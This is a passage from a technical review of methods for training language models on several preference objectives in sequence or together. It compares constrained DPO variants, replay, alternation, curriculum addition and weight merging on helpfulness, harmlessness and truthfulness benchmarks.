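| Llama 3 | HelpSteer2 | 51.9 / 66.2 / 91.3 | 72.9 / 68.2 / 68.8 | 66.5 / 62.0 / 67.7 |
| Mistral | UltraFeedback | 27.1 / 68.1 / 78.0 | 72.9 / 75.5 / 75.5 | 66.6 / 61.6 / 65.3 |
| Mistral | HelpSteer2 | 39.2 / 84.0 / 88.1 | 73.2 / 65.2 / 67.1 | 66.0 / 56.3 / 65.3 |

In all four settings, SPO protected the first objective but lost some performance on the last. The tradeoff was excellent on Mistral, where SPO gained over 40 points of harmlessness and lost 5 to 10 points of truthfulness, but much less favorable on Llama 3. In a test using UltraFeedback with only harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives, SPO on Llama 3 did worse than plain DPO on both.

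Lin and colleagues weighted all objectives equally instead of setting α to 0.1. If they followed the formula they print for a related method, equal weighting amounts to setting α to 1 and raising β. They therefore tested a much stronger constraint than Lou and colleagues recommend, and part of the protection may come from the higher β. *STAGE* also includes an adapted SPO among its baselines, but splits the data by source as a proxy for objective.

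OrthAlign restricts the weight updates without changing the loss. After stage 1, it uses singular value decomposition to split the adapter's change to each weight matrix into directions ranked by strength. The strongest directions carry most of what the model learned in stage 1, so OrthAlign confines later updates to some of the weakest. To decide how many, it amplifies the weakest directions and measures how much the implicit reward of the chosen responses in the stage 1 data falls. It then opens as many directions to later updates as it can while keeping, by default, at least two-thirds of that reward.

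The number of free directions plays the same role as α. On Llama 3, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 free directions to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness hardly changed beyond 14. Unlike SPO, the method needs some of the stage 1 pairs to make the choice. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the earlier objective depends, to a first approximation, only on the protected directions, so it assumes most of what needs to be proved.

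Lin and colleagues also added the projection to other methods, again on Llama 3 with harmlessness first.

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| SPO | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| Plain DPO with projection | 93.8% | 65.7% |
| SPO with projection | 92.9% | 67.3% |

The projection made a large difference and SPO's term almost none. However, a model that Lin and colleagues trained on harmlessness alone gave 90.4% harmless responses, fewer than the projected model gave after a further stage on helpfulness. Protection alone can't raise harmlessness above the level reached in stage 1, so something else, perhaps variation between runs, must also have contributed.

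*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a related projection, computed from 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code, to protect general abilities during safety training. The small sample suggests that a developer wouldn't need to keep much old data for this kind of constraint, although the paper doesn't use it to protect an earlier preference objective.

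### Predicting whether a constraint is needed

All of these methods leave the developer to set the strength of the protection, or a threshold that determines it. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, instead calculate it from the data. They consider a single DPO run on preference pairs whose responses also have a separate score, such as a safety rating or length. A pair conflicts if the preferred response has the worse score. Conflicting pairs push the model's average score down and the others push it up, so they compare the two forces before training:

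$$\rho = \frac{\text{total score advantage of preferred responses in matching pairs}}{\text{total score disadvantage of preferred responses in conflicting pairs}}$$

If ρ is at least 1, the data is self-correcting and plain DPO is enough. If ρ is 0.6, CoDPO gives conflicting pairs an average weight of 0.6, with the lowest weights for the most severe conflicts. During training, it also shifts each pair's margin based on the difference in scores, as SPO does with $\alpha\beta\phi_1$, and strengthens the shift if the model's average score starts to fall.

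The diagnosis was right on all six datasets they tried. Five needed intervention, including HelpSteer2 with length as the score, where annotators preferred the longer response in 57% of pairs. The sixth, PKU-SafeRLHF with a safety score, corrected itself. That fits Wachi and colleagues' mild results on the same data, and Lou and colleagues' decision to make the problem harder by adding refusals.

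The same check could work between stages, with the stage 1 model's implicit reward as the score. ρ is then at least 1 exactly when the average of $\phi_1$ over the stage 2 pairs isn't negative. Computing that average takes one pass through the new data. Liu and Yan don't try this, but the eight runs by Bhandari and colleagues allow a rough test, using held-out pairs in place of the training pairs. In all four runs on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, the average stage 1 margin on the second objective's pairs was negative, and the first objective's margin later fell. In all four runs on PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, the average was positive, and the first objective's margin later rose.

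To a first approximation, how training on one objective affects the other depends on the product $g_1 \cdot g_2$, which is the same in both directions. So if helpfulness training has lowered the margins on the safety pairs, safety training will probably lower the margins on the helpfulness pairs.

The check would still have missed the fall in helpfulness accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, because the average margin rose there. A developer should therefore also look at the share of pairs on which $\phi_1$ is negative.

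## Keeping earlier objectives in the training data

SPO and its relatives protect an earlier objective with little or none of its data. A developer who still has the data can train on some of it again. Methods that do this fall between pure stages and a full mixture:

| Procedure | What the model trains on |
| --- | --- |
| Pure stages | One dataset after another |
| Replay | The new dataset and a sample of the old ones |
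| Alternation | All objectives, but only one per training step |
| Cumulative addition | A growing set of objectives that never drops any |
| Full mixture | All objectives from the start |

Published tests of the three methods in the middle rarely use DPO alone on conflicting preference datasets. Most add SFT, and one uses reinforcement learning instead, so they're indirect evidence about DPO.

### How much replay should be enough

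Forgetting occurs when training steps on the new data raise the loss on the old data. Replayed pairs push that loss back down. Let $\rho$ be the share of replayed pairs in each batch, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ again be the gradients of the old and new losses, with an angle $\theta$ between them. To a first approximation, the old loss stops rising when

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \;\ge\; -\cos\theta\,\frac{\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|}$$

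If the old and new gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.1, a replay share of 9% is enough. If the new gradient is five times as long, which is plausible once the model has fitted the old pairs, the required share rises to 33%. The lowest cosine that Bhandari and colleagues measured was −0.007, which would require a share of less than 1% with equally long gradients, though noise probably made their measured cosines closer to zero than the true values.

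The replayed sample also has to represent the old dataset. One percent of a 9,000-pair dataset is 90 pairs, which a model could memorise while losing the general preference they express.

The effect of replay depends on the reference model. If stage 2 uses the stage 1 model as its reference, every replayed pair starts with a margin of zero, as if it were new. Ideal training would then add the first reward a second time and end at $\pi_0\exp(2R_1/\beta)$ on those prompts. If stage 2 uses the original model instead, a pair that ended stage 1 with a margin of 3 keeps that margin and starts with about a tenth of the weight of a pair with zero margin. Replay with the stage 1 model as the reference therefore strengthens the old preference, while replay with the original model mainly restores it where it has weakened. A developer could also use both references, by storing the original model's log-probabilities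 for the replayed pairs and using the stage 1 model only for the new pairs.

### Replaying 1% of past data

An early method for learning preferences in sequence, first released in 2023, holds old pairs at their old targets. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, keep 1% of each past dataset and merge it with the new data. For each prompt in task $t$, the method computes target probabilities over the ranked responses:

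$$P^*_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(A(y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model from the previous task and $A$ is a score that depends only on a response's rank. With two responses, the linear version of $A$ is 0.5 for the chosen one and −0.5 for the rejected one. The target reward margin is therefore 1, and training stops increasing the margin once the model reaches it. A replayed pair keeps the target from its own task, so COPR doesn't add the old reward twice.

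Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 7B on three tasks: answering questions from HH-RLHF, summarising forum posts, and completing film reviews in a positive tone. Separate preference models scored the responses from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the average change in scores on earlier tasks between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence.

| Method, all with 1% replay | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Change on earlier tasks |
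| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.848 | −0.026 |
| COPR, linear scores | 0.836 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.863 | +0.006 |
| COPR, normally distributed scores | 0.856 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.855 | −0.021 |

COPR's advantage over DPO is small, and the version that forgot more also finished with higher scores on the first two tasks. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of replay because every method used the same 1% replay, and DPO was not run without it. The tasks also involve different kinds of text. HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness data formed a single task, so the experiment didn't test whether replay could preserve one while the model trained on the other.

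### LifeAlign

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025; published at AAAI 2026) used a longer sequence that does separate the two. It combines replay with a modified DPO loss and an edit to the weights after each task.

For replay, it shuffles a buffer of old pairs into the new data. After each task, it adds a random 20% of that task's pairs to the buffer and discards the oldest pairs if the buffer is full. The loss is

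$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 \log\sigma(m)$$

where $m$ is the reward margin. The squared factor makes the loss concentrate on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Ordinary DPO reduces a pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.05 as its margin grows from 0 to 3. With the extra factor, the weight falls from 0.30 to 0.0003. Well-remembered old pairs therefore have almost no effect, while forgotten ones still do. This works only if the margins use a reference from before the old task was learned, since a moving reference would reset them all to zero. Li and colleagues describe the reference as the "unadapted" model.

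The third part edits the LoRA update that each task produces. LifeAlign uses singular value decomposition to keep the strongest directions, which together hold 90% of the update's squared size, and discards the rest as noise. It then halves the part of the update that lies along the updates from earlier tasks. Li and colleagues treat this overlap as conflict, but it can also occur because the tasks agree, and the method halves it in both cases.

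Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on six tasks in the order shown below. A DeepSeek model rated the final model's responses against reference answers. "Plain replay" draws 20% of the training data for each new task from a buffer of 3,000 examples.

| Task | Plain stages | Plain replay | LifeAlign | All tasks together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (Capybara) | 34.7 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 52.9 |
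| Answering like a human expert (HC3) | 37.7 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 50.2 | 47.9 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 34.6 | 31.8 | 46.5 | 54.0 |
| Safety (Safe-RLHF) | 43.1 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 66.9 | 64.9 | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| Average | 44.5 | 49.1 | 57.4 | 57.0 |

(The published average for plain stages is 39.7, which doesn't match the six individual scores. The table uses their actual mean.)

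Plain replay recovered about 15 points on each of the first two tasks but did not improve helpfulness or harmlessness on HH-RLHF. Both scored slightly lower than with plain stages, though differences this small could be chance. Helpfulness ended 22 points below the model trained on all tasks together, so a replay share of 20% was not enough here to protect helpfulness, the objective that most needed it.

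LifeAlign did much better than plain replay, mostly because of the weight edit. Adding only the modified loss to plain replay raised the average from 49.1 to 51.8, while adding only the weight edit raised it to 55.6. LifeAlign's advantage varied by base model, from 8.3 points on Qwen to 3.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 on Mistral 7B, where plain replay already averaged 59.4.

The experiment also compares training in stages with training on a mixture, and the mixture did 12.5 points better. But every task began with three passes of SFT, at a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO that followed. The SFT may have caused much of the forgetting, so the gap is probably larger than it would be with DPO alone.

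### How large a sample to keep

COPR and LifeAlign each report one replay setting, so neither shows how the result changes with the share. The nearest thing to a sweep in DPO comes from Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*. Their method, COFS-DPO, trains a separate adapter for each domain and then uses a retained sample from both to find the best weighted combination of the two. They tested it on summaries of forum posts about relationships and of posts on 28 other topics. With GPT-2 Small, a separate preference model gave these scores:

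| Examples kept | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First domain | 5.99 | 6.18 | 6.40 | 6.37 | 6.31 |
| Second domain | 5.16 | 5.34 | 5.64 | 5.59 | 5.61 |

Scores stop improving at 500 examples. That's unsurprising because the examples are only used to set how much of each adapter to use, whereas in ordinary replay they are used to update millions of parameters. There was also little forgetting to prevent. Under plain DPO, the first domain's score rose slightly after training on the second, from 5.75 to 5.77.

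The missing experiment is to take the HH-RLHF sequence in which helpfulness fell by 69%, replay 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% helpfulness pairs during the harmlessness stage, and repeat the runs with each choice of reference model. The number of harmlessness pairs would have to stay the same, because otherwise a higher replay share would also mean less training on harmlessness.

Replay can also limit the errors that build up over rounds of training on a single objective. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the model generates new responses and uses its own implicit reward to label them. Because that reward is imperfect, each round mixes the new pairs with some from the original preference dataset.

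### Replay without the original data

A developer who has the weights but not the old data can have the model write its own replay examples. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), examples generated this way closely resembled the old training data and eliminated forgetting. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on those examples worked slightly better than ordinary training on them. These results concern supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the stage 1 model could write pairs of responses and label them with its implicit reward, but training on those pairs would also replay its labelling mistakes. In the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, the implicit reward ranked a third of new helpfulness pairs wrongly.

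Developers can also replay substitute data when the original data is unavailable. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that using a public corpus in place of Qwen's unreleased pretraining data still greatly reduced forgetting during continued pretraining. However, loss on the substitute data was a less reliable guide to how much task performance the model had lost. Replay can only protect what the available examples cover, so replaying a public helpfulness dataset may not preserve everything the model learned from a company's private data.

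### Alternating between objectives

A developer can switch between objectives throughout training instead of replaying a sample. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, propose two ways to do this, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT. Both alternate between SFT and DPO rather than between preference datasets.

The case for alternation starts with a proof that sequential training can fail. It models the probability of a response as proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi_{y,x})$, where $\theta$ contains the trainable parameters and $\phi_{y,x}$ is a fixed vector of features with limited length. This describes a language model exactly only if training changes nothing but the output layer. Let $f_{\text{DPO}}$ and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ be the two losses and $\lambda$ the weight on DPO. The theorem states that there are datasets for which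 DPO followed by equally long SFT gives parameters $\hat\theta$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\hat\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta\big(\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)\big)\Big] = \Omega(1)$$

for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The notation $\Omega(1)$ means that the gap stays above some positive constant however long both stages last.

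The proof needs only one case where sequential training fails. It uses a model with a single parameter, trained on one preference pair that pushes the parameter down and one SFT example that pushes it up. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the best compromise is −5, but sequential training always ends above 0 if it runs long enough. The theorem therefore shows that sequential training fails on some data, but doesn't show that it fails on typical data.

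The example also doesn't carry over directly to two DPO stages. Suppose a second preference pair replaces the SFT example and pushes the parameter up as hard as the first pushes it down. If the reference moves to the stage 1 model and both stages use the same settings, stage 2 returns the parameter to its starting value, which is also the best compromise when the two pairs have equal weight. If the original model remains the reference, stage 2 overshoots that value. The failure in the proof therefore depends partly on SFT having no reference model to limit its updates.

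ALRIGHT flips a weighted coin at every step. It takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise, so on average it minimises the weighted sum of the two losses. Under the same assumptions, its gap shrinks towards zero at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. MAXRIGHT instead compares

$$\lambda\big(f_{\text{DPO}} - f^*_{\text{DPO}}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\lambda)\big(f_{\text{SFT}} - f^*_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

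and trains on whichever is larger. The starred terms are the best losses reached by training on each objective alone, which takes two extra runs. To save time, the version used in the main experiments makes a full comparison only every ten steps.

Fernando and colleagues trained adapters on Llama 3 8B with instruction data written by GPT-4 and preference pairs from a version of HH-RLHF. For this model, they did SFT first in the sequential runs, and the number of passes for each objective matched $\lambda$. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained models' responses with those in the HH-RLHF test set.

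| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Weighted sum of both losses | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

All three joint methods beat the sequential one by at least 18 points. The sequential model probably had a low win rate on preference prompts because it had lost some of the writing style it learned from GPT-4's answers, which a GPT-4 judge would tend to favour. Forgetting DPO can't be the whole explanation, because DPO was the last training stage in the sequential runs. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by only about three points across all the runs.

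Training order had the expected effect on a smaller model, Pythia 1B. When SFT came last, the model was biased towards the SFT objective, even though it had five passes of DPO and only one of SFT.

The main advantage of alternation over the weighted sum was speed, since computing both losses at every step increased the running time by up to 58% on Llama, while alternation added little. This advantage disappears with two preference datasets, because both use the same loss and their pairs can share a batch. ALRIGHT would then be mixed DPO with one dataset per batch and $\lambda$ as the mixing ratio. MAXRIGHT would become an adaptive mixture similar to AutoMixAlign, which also favours the dataset whose loss is furthest above that of a specialist model.

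When MAXRIGHT on Pythia compared the losses only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the objectives and never settled near a good compromise. This result applies to the choice between stages and mixtures because long blocks of training on one objective are short stages. They brought back the problem that alternation was meant to solve.

### Adding objectives one at a time

Cumulative addition starts with one objective and gradually adds the others without dropping any. *STAGE*, released in August 2026, does this for 15 objectives. It uses the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, and a large Qwen model scores every response on all 15 objectives, so it doesn't train on preference pairs.

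A trial run of 50 steps on all the objectives determines the order. The difficulty of objective $i$ is

$$d_i = \tfrac12\big(1-\text{gain}_i\big) + \tfrac12\,\text{volatility}_i$$

where gain is the relative improvement during the trial and volatility is the standard deviation of the score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The hardest objectives come first. In practice, this put creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity at the start, and helpfulness and ethical compliance among the last.

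The method adds the next objective when training looks stable. For every active objective, it measures how far the current average score is below the best in that stage. Both the gap in the latest batch and the sum of recent gaps must be small. If that doesn't happen within 100 steps, the method adds the next objective anyway. As written, both tests would pass on the first batch of every stage, when the current score is also the best so far, so the software presumably enforces a minimum stage length. The tests measure only stability, so an objective that hasn't improved at all can pass.

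Within a stage, objectives with lower scores get more weight. Each objective's weight is proportional to $\exp(1-r)$, where $r$ is its score between 0 and 1, so the weakest objective gets at most 2.7 times as much weight as the strongest.

The table shows average scores on 16 benchmarks. In simultaneous training, the judge combined all 15 criteria into a single score from the start.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3 8B |
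| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| Simultaneous training | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 |
| Adapted SPO, 15 stages | 6.6 | 23.1 |

On average, STAGE scores more than five points higher than simultaneous training on both Qwen and Llama, but nearly all of the lead comes from two OR-Bench benchmarks, one with toxic prompts and the other with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the harmless prompts, Qwen scored 63.9 with STAGE and 5.5 with simultaneous training. Without these two benchmarks, Qwen averages 40.3 with STAGE and 40.7 with simultaneous training, and STAGE's lead on Llama shrinks to 1.1 points.

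The gradual introduction of objectives may not be what reduced over-refusal without losing safety. A version on Qwen with the adaptive weights but without the stability tests or the difficulty order scored 88.2 and 51.5 on the two benchmarks, compared with 89.0 and 63.9 for the full method. Adding the stability tests raised the overall average from 38.1 to 42.2, and adding the difficulty order raised it to 44.8. The experiments don't include a run with all 15 objectives active from the start under the same weights, which would be the fairest comparison with a mixture. Each result comes from a single run.

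Adapted SPO's average score of 6.6 is weak evidence against training in stages, because training probably damaged the model's ability to respond at all. The model fell below its starting point on 13 of the 16 benchmarks, and it scored 9.4% on a benchmark for identifying toxic text, far worse than guessing. A model that had only forgotten some preferences would still give usable answers. Running the stages in the opposite order gave a similar average, 5.2.

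The setup was also a poor test of sequential objectives. It split the data into 15 parts by source, as a stand-in for the 15 objectives, although the paper lists only ten sources. Each stage also used the previous model as its reference. In the ideal analysis, 15 such stages allow as much drift as one stage with β divided by 15, which could contribute to a collapse regardless of the data. An adapted version of Curri-DPO with three stages scored 36.4 on the same model, so DPO itself wasn't the problem.

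### Data, storage and compute

Old preference pairs rarely take up too much storage to keep. At 5 kilobytes each, 100,000 pairs take up half a gigabyte, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at standard 16-bit precision. SPO doesn't use the old pairs, but it requires the earlier models, or at least their log-probabilities on the new pairs, so it can easily take more storage than replay. LifeAlign requires both a buffer of pairs and the adapter update from every earlier task.

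Replay also adds little compute. Suppose six datasets of equal size arrive one after another, and training once on each takes one unit of compute, or six in total. If replayed pairs make up 20% of every stage after the first, the total rises to 7.25 units. Retraining from scratch on the full mixture whenever a dataset arrives takes 21 units. Replay loses this advantage if all six datasets are available at the start, since a single mixed run takes only six units.

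STAGE has a different drawback, which is that a strong model has to score every new response during training. The scorer rates a response on all 15 objectives in one query, but the developer still has to run a 235-billion-parameter model to train a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

Access to the old data is the harder constraint. Zhang and colleagues cite privacy as one reason not to retrain on everything, and Li and colleagues plan a version of LifeAlign without replay for the same reason. If users can have their data deleted, developers must also delete it from the replay buffer, and a buffer of 90 pairs may no longer represent the old objective after a few deletions.

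## Merging models trained on separate objectives

In model merging, a developer trains a separate DPO model on each dataset, always from the same starting model, and then combines the models' weights arithmetically. Because the runs are separate, training on one dataset can't erase what was learned from another, and the developer doesn't have to choose a mixing ratio before training. However, the merge itself can hurt performance, because weights that work well in separate models may not work well together.

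### Averaging weights and adding changes

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the starting model and $\theta_i$ the weights after DPO on dataset $i$. The simplest merge is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Ramé et al. (2023) apply this average to models trained on different rewards, a method they call rewarded soups. Varying the weights $w_i$ gives a range of trade-offs without further training.

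Task arithmetic merges models by adding their weight changes to the shared starting weights $\theta_0$. The change for model $i$, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, is called a task vector, and the merged model is $\theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i$. With $n$ models, setting $\lambda$ to $1/n$ gives the plain average of their weights, while setting it to 1 applies every change in full.

A made-up model with only two weights shows how the main methods differ.

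| Model | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| After helpfulness training | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| After safety training | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Equal average | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Task vectors added in full | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.303 | 1.904 |
| TIES | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| DARE (one random draw), then average | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Training raised the first weight in both models, so any merge raises it too. It moved the second weight by +0.3 in one model and −0.5 in the other, and averaging nearly cancels the two changes. If that weight mattered to both objectives, the averaged model loses most of what each model had learned in it.

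### Methods that deal with conflicting changes

TIES resolves such conflicts by vote. It first trims each task vector, resetting all but the largest changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total and averages only the changes with that sign:

$$s_j = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \tau_{ij}\Big), \qquad \tau_{\text{merged},\,j} = \operatorname{mean}\{\tau_{ij} : \operatorname{sign}(\tau_{ij}) = s_j\}$$

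In the example, the changes to the second weight add up to −0.2, so the merge keeps only the safety model's change of −0.5, in full.

DARE randomly drops each change with probability $p$ and divides the remaining changes by $1-p$, which keeps the expected change the same. If $p = 0.5$, the helpfulness model might keep only its first change, doubled to 0.8, and the safety model only its second, doubled to −1.0. These changes don't conflict, though another random draw could have kept ones that do. DARE-TIES applies DARE and then TIES.

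SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors and $t$ is the share of the second model,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\theta_1 \sin((1-t)\Omega) + \theta_2 \sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

When two models have barely moved from a common start, the angle Ω is tiny and the arc is almost straight. At 0.01 radians, the halfway point differs from the plain average by about one part in 80,000. SLERP and averaging should therefore give almost identical results on DPO models, unless something else in the setup differs.

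The remaining methods treat each weight matrix as a whole. Like OrthAlign, TSVM splits each model's change to a matrix into ranked directions, $\Delta_i = U_i S_i V_i^\top$, and keeps the strongest. It then replaces the directions from all the models with the nearest set that are at right angles to each other, and adds the pieces back together:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i U_i^{\perp} S_i V_i^{\perp\top}$$

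Separating the directions reduces interference, but it also makes a change that two models share count roughly once instead of twice.

Yang and colleagues built RESM on top of TSVM, with two additions. The first reweights the models within each layer according to their outliers, meaning changes more than three standard deviations above the average for their row. According to the formula, a model with larger outliers gets more weight, although the paper's appendix describes the opposite. The second addition adapts the number of directions kept to the layer:

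$$k = \lfloor d\,(0.2 + 0.6\,\Omega_{\text{sparse}})\rfloor$$

Here $d$ is the size of the matrix and $\Omega_{\text{sparse}}$ is the share of weights that changed by less than 0.1. This adaptation probably has no effect under DPO. Yang and colleagues trained with a learning rate of at most 0.0000005, and their optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step. Even 5,000 steps in the same direction would change a weight by only about 0.0025. Unless the software rescales the changes first, every weight counts as unchanged and RESM keeps 80% of the directions in every layer.

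### What an ideal merge would produce

Merging sounds like an alternative to training in stages, but under ideal conditions the two can give the same model. Suppose the changes are small enough that each response's log-probability responds to them linearly. The effects of the task vectors then add up:

$$\log \pi_{\text{merged}} \approx \log \pi_0 + \sum_i w_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_0} + \text{constant}$$

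Ideal DPO on dataset $i$ gives $\pi_i \propto \pi_0\exp(R_i/\beta)$, so the merged model is

$$\pi_{\text{merged}} \propto \pi_0 \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i/\beta\Big)$$

When every $w_i$ is 1, the merged model matches the result of ideal sequential DPO with a moving reference. Weighting two models at one half each gives the result of running the same two stages with β doubled.

The formula also shows that averaging can dilute what each model learned. If the datasets share no prompts and training has no side effects, only the helpfulness model changes its behavior on the helpfulness prompts. An equal average of two models keeps half of that change, and an average of five keeps a fifth. Mixed training avoids this dilution. Adding the task vectors in full does too, but it moves the weights further from their starting values, which makes the linear approximation less reliable.

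That approximation seems to hold better for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes merging GPT-2 Medium models trained separately on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Merging lowered the DPO models' scores from 0.668 to 0.641 on helpfulness and from 0.645 to 0.619 on harmlessness. The SFT models lost about four times as much, 0.110 and 0.102. The paper links the smaller loss to task vectors that overlap far less under DPO. But GPT-2 Medium is very small by current standards. The scale of the merged changes was also chosen for each target task, so the two merged scores may come from different models.

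*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the approximation can fail badly under SFT. When a maths expert and a code expert based on Qwen3-4B were merged, accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50% as the weight on the code expert rose, and no intermediate merge matched both experts. When a model that reasons at length was merged with one that answers directly, the merged model wrote long or short answers depending on which expert had more weight, regardless of what the prompt asked for.

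### The Cohere study's merges

The main evidence that merging beats mixing comes from Aakanksha and colleagues at Cohere. They merged the model trained only on general preference data with the one trained only on safety data, then compared the merged model with the one trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data. The table shows the DPO results, averaged over six languages.

| Model | Fall in harmful output | General win rate |
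| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% safety mixture | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear average | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 55.9% | 78.5% |

Merging with SLERP beat the mixture by 3.1 points on harm and 7.0 points on the general win rate, which Aakanksha and colleagues consider the best balance. Merging with TIES gained 10.4 points on harm but lost 7.4 points on the win rate.

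The safety-only model is a much harder baseline to beat. It reduced harm more than any merge. Its general win rate matched the linear average's and was well above TIES's. Only SLERP and DARE-TIES had higher win rates, by 3.0 and 3.5 points, and those differences could be due to chance. A developer with this data could have trained on the safety pairs alone, without merging or mixing, and got a safer model that was about as useful.

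The comparison with the mixture is also unequal. The merges combine a general model with one trained only on safety data, so they may emphasize safety more than a mixture with 15% safety data does. A mixture with 50% safety data would have been a fairer comparison for an equally weighted merge. Aakanksha and colleagues also tried five values for the merge weights but used one fixed ratio for the mixture.

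SLERP's lead over the linear average is surprising because the two formulas should give nearly the same weights. A likelier cause is gradient weighting, which the study used with every method except the linear average. This setting changes the blend gradually across the layers, so one end of the merged model can come entirely from the safety model and the other entirely from the general one. SLERP's lead may therefore be due to which layers came from which model rather than to spherical interpolation.

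Aakanksha and colleagues report that, in a separate test, the linear average reduced harm more than the 15% mixture did, even when the safety model had a weight of only 0.3. In the main comparison, however, the linear average did worse than the mixture on harm under both DPO and SFT. These results are hard to reconcile unless the main comparison used an even lower safety weight.

TIES is the least predictable of the four methods. Under DPO, it produced a safe but less useful merge, possibly because refusal training makes large, consistent changes that determine most of the sign votes. Under SFT, the pattern was reversed, and TIES had the weakest safety result of all the merges, with a 45.2% fall in harm, but a general win rate of 74.9%. These results are averages over languages, and individual languages differ. In English, the linear average of the DPO models did about 25% worse than the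 mixture on safety, and TIES did 14.5% worse on general performance.

Aakanksha and colleagues also asked whether to merge before or after preference training, using SLERP throughout.

| Procedure | Fall in harmful output | General win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, then merge | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| SFT, then DPO, then merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| SFT, then merge, then DPO | 61.2% | 74.0% |

Running DPO after merging gave a safer model, while merging after DPO gave a more useful one.

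### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues merged five DPO models, one for each group in their ten-dataset comparison, in 13 ways. The table shows some of these merges alongside their best mixture. All columns except the last are for Llama 3.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered | Normalised gain, Llama | Normalised gain, Mistral |
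| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hummer mixture | 60.4 | 55.6% | 92.1% | 50.1% | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Rewarded soup | 59.9 | 57.6% | 90.9% | 50.1% | +9.6% | −0.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3% | 91.4% | 28.3% | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3% | 89.1% | 29.1% | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| DARE | 59.6 | 57.0% | 91.9% | 38.8% | +6.2% | +0.6% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2% | 89.4% | 67.8% | +13.0% | +2.5% |
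| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2% | 89.9% | 69.3% | +15.0% | +3.4% |

RESM ranked first on both Llama and Mistral, but merging did not consistently beat mixing. In the published figures, nine of the 13 merges scored below the best mixture on each model. Six merges on Llama still fall below the mixture after its gain is corrected to 8.8%.

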